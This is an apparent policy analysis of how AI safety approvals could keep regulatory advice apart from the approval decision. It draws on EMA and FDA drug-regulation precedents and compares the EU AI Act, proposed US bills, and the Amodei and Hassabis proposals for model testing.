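If the approval criteria aren't fixed before the results are in, an approver can explain away bad results. The FDA had this freedom with aducanumab. Fixing the criteria beforehand removes much of that freedom, whoever makes the final decision. The developer also knows what to aim for, so an approver can help without suggesting a design.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps some independence when it advises companies. Its advice on trial design doesn't bind the agency or the company, and its standards change as the science develops, so a company that follows the advice can still fail to win approval.

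If the advice bound EMA, companies could plan with more confidence, but the agency might have to approve a drug on evidence it no longer believed. A regulator can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would make it reconsider. For the AI assistant, the regulator could agree that the safeguards must stop 99% of harmful requests in a specified test, and that the agreement lapses if someone publishes a new kind of attack. The developer would then know which risks it was taking.

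Criteria fixed in advance can still be wrong, and a regulator that helped choose a test may not notice that it measures the wrong thing. Drug regulators can draw on decades of earlier trials to choose a good endpoint, but AI developers and regulators have far less to go on. A second reviewer should therefore ideally examine the criteria before the tests begin, when they are easy to change and nobody knows whom a change would favour.

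Regulators can also publish criteria for everyone. EMA receives 500 to 600 requests for advice each year, and refers companies to its general guidance when that already answers the question. Publishing criteria saves the regulator from repeating the same advice in private. It also treats competitors equally, though all of them can then prepare for the same test.

### A published record of advice

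Outsiders can't account for a regulator's influence on a safety case if they don't know about it. In 2017, EMA disclosed in its public report on a medicine whether the company had received scientific advice, but not what the advice was. The advice stayed confidential until the assessment ended, and after that people had to request it case by case.

Companies told the Ombudsman that publishing EMA's advice early would reveal their plans to competitors and discourage companies from asking for it. Some said the advice was their property. Civil society groups wanted EMA to publish it with the public report, so that outsiders could see whether companies had tried to get round the guidelines and other developers could learn from the answers.

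Publishing after the decision answers most of the companies' objection, because competitors can already see the product by then. In January 2019, during the inquiry, EMA began including the topics of the advice in its assessment reports on all new medicines. That November, it agreed to add a log with the coordinators' names. It had earlier told O'Reilly that it might need to withhold names in controversial areas, such as animal testing, and that it would not name its own staff because outsiders might put pressure on them. Such pressure is a real risk of openness, but outsiders need to know who gave the advice to check for self-review.

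The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019) says that EMA would publish the advice once the medicine could be sold. This would leave out advice on medicines that were never approved. To find out whether EMA is lenient towards designs it has endorsed, researchers need to see the endorsed designs that it later turned down.

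A useful record would also show what changed and who proposed it. If a log records only that the two sides discussed safeguards in March, readers can't tell whether the regulator or the developer proposed a classifier. METR's separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised reports on Opus 4.6 come much closer to what readers need. For a safety case, the approver could publish the first complete draft, its own written comments and the final version together, after removing anything that would help an attacker.

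People may respond to such a record by moving important conversations to the telephone. A rule that the approver may rely only on the record would discourage this. It would also let a second reviewer see which doubts the first one had raised and how the developer had answered them.

### Rotation

Moving reviewers between developers helps keep them from becoming too familiar with any one developer. The best evidence for this is the study of recalls after FDA factory inspections. However, a reviewer new to a reactor or a frontier model may need months to become useful, whereas an inspector can learn a factory's layout in a day.

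EMA tends to prefer continuity. Its appointment rules are meant to secure the best expertise throughout a medicine's lifecycle, and if several companies apply to sell generic copies of the same drug, the rules give priority to the same rapporteur to keep the assessments consistent. So although EMA separates the roles by bringing in a new person between the advice and the assessment, it then has reason to keep that person rather than rotate the role.

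An approver with two lead reviewers could replace them at different times, so that one always knows the system while the other is still asking basic questions. A new generation of AI models would be a natural time to replace one of them. The approver would have to make sure that the departing reviewer wrote down any unresolved doubts, because otherwise only the developer would remember them.

Rotating reviewers does little if everyone in the office thinks alike. It also leaves an inspector who hopes to work for the developer next year with a reason to please it, whatever post she holds. Waiting periods before such moves, like those Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors, address this more directly.

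### Protected dissent

A group can reach agreement by excluding its critics rather than persuading them, as the FDA's working group on aducanumab did when it stopped inviting its statisticians. Protecting dissenters means letting them attend the meetings, see the evidence and publish their disagreement without damage to their careers.

EMA and the national agencies treated consensus as a safeguard in itself. One biased expert has a harder time controlling a decision made by 30 people, but consensus can also hide a minority's good objection. O'Reilly's staff asked whether EMA's public reports could mention diverging views, and EMA said it would consider what more it could publish. Publishing the votes and the reasons for dissent would take almost no extra work. Members of the American reactor committee can already attach their own comments to its reports.

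An approver can assign someone to argue against the case, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs do. But if the same person always has to object, colleagues may stop listening and may feel less obliged to object themselves.

The evidence for protected dissent comes mainly from cases where critics were overruled or excluded, and inquiries rarely examine critics who were wrong. Some dissent will delay a good product for no benefit. An approver can limit the delay by requiring a written answer to each objection without giving every objector a veto.

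### What AI laws and bills require

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act bars certifiers, which it calls notified bodies, from consultancy and any other activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement. Notified bodies, their managers and their assessors may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The rule resembles the one for medical devices but has a narrower reach, because the developers of most high-risk systems may assess their own compliance and a frontier model needs no certificate before release.

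Article 57 of the EU AI Act, however, allows officials' advice to influence the assessment. It requires member states to set up sandboxes, in which officials supervise the testing of new AI systems and explain the rules. Afterwards, the officials write an exit report on what the developer did and what resulted. A notified body should take this report positively into account, to speed up its assessment to a reasonable extent.

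The people who advised the developer therefore do not certify its system, but the certifier starts with a friendly account from them. If their report listed the officials' suggestions and showed which ones the developer had adopted, the certifier would know what to check most closely. A general endorsement would instead encourage it to leave some areas unchecked. The report is made public only if both the developer and the officials agree.

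US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models before release, and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

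The bill would generally allow deployment only if the developer carried out the NSA's recommendations, which would make joint shaping a legal condition of release. If the NSA recommended a classifier and the developer added it, the developer would have met the condition even if the classifier worked badly. To prevent this, someone would have to test whether the modified model resolved the original concern, preferably someone who hadn't recommended the classifier.

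A developer could also release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but reviews of the models that raise the hardest questions are the most likely to run late. Ireland's utilities regulator stops the clock while it waits for more information, which at least prevents applicants from benefiting from slow answers.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This resembles EMA's argument about scarce experts and has the same limit, because outside testers could check the NSA's work without replacing it. The government could give a few of them clearances, or the NSA could have one team recommend changes and another test the result.

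A different bill would give more of the work to outsiders. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. Developers would publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and independent verification organisations, overseen by the Commerce Department, would audit them. Auditors who give no advice wouldn't be reviewing their own work. But if developers can choose and pay the auditors, the Gujarat trial suggests that the auditors won't be very independent.

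The draft would also override state laws on AI models for three years, which could affect California's SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has government bodies verify their claims. The state doesn't approve models, so advising developers can't compromise an approval decision, but the state also can't use SB 53 to hold back a model that worries officials.

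Ziosi and colleagues think that California needs to strengthen its evaluators. The pool of experts is small, as the moves of their own contributors show. Since working on their report, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Any AI regulator that wants separate advisers, assessors and second reviewers will recruit from much the same group of people as the companies do.

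### Who should hold the power

The heads of the main AI companies broadly agree that frontier models should be tested in the United States before release, but they disagree about who should do it. In an essay published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and auditing, and for an agency modelled on the FAA with the legal power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models (Turan, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market without any of the standards or procedures he had asked for.

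A federal agency can refuse an application without losing a customer, because it doesn't depend on developers choosing it. But it can still lack expertise, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. A new AI agency might also be tempted to delegate work to developers' employees, since the companies pay much better and would have most of the experts.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body instead. According to TechCentral, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, and most of its board would be independent technical experts. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United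 States.

The Gujarat trial also paid its auditors from a central fund, and its results suggest that this kind of funding can work if no developer controls its own reviewer. But the body would still depend on the industry as a whole for money. If every large developer wanted an easier test, the main obstacle would be an independent majority on the board, and much would depend on who appointed those members. An agency funded by Congress has a different weakness, because a hostile Congress can cut its budget.

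The voluntary stage is the weaker part of the plan. Hassabis expects companies to take part because being tested will be prestigious. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that with voluntary compliance, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". A developer could also withdraw when it expected to fail, which is when the test would be most useful.

TechCentral adds that the government would keep its power to impose export controls even with the tests and a planned process for fixing faults after release. A developer could pass every published test and still have to negotiate with the Commerce Department, as Anthropic did. Senior officials have also shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI".

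The table compares these arrangements. A dash means that the relevant articles of the AI Act, or the press accounts of a bill or proposal, mention no such safeguard.

| | Advice kept apart from the decision | Second reviewer | Criteria fixed in advance | Advice published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA's current rules | In principle, with exceptions | At least one rapporteur who did not lead the advice | Partly, since advice on trials doesn't bind EMA | Log, after approval |
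| EU AI Act, Articles 31 and 57 | Yes, for certifiers | — | — | Exit reports, if both sides agree |
| American AI Security Act | No, release depends on the NSA's own recommendations | — | — | — |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | — | Outside auditors check developers' plans | Developers publish their own plans | — |
| Amodei's agency | — | — | Safety standards, with no details | — |
| Hassabis's standards body | — | — | Published test protocol | — |

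The accounts of the American bills and proposals don't mention rotation or protection for dissenters either. An agency could add both through its internal rules, and could also choose to separate advisers from assessors. But EMA took more than five years to put its promise to the Ombudsman into its published procedures. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its own experts' doubts from the public until Congress required it to disclose them. A law that gives an AI regulator the power to recommend changes should therefore also require it to publish those recommendations.
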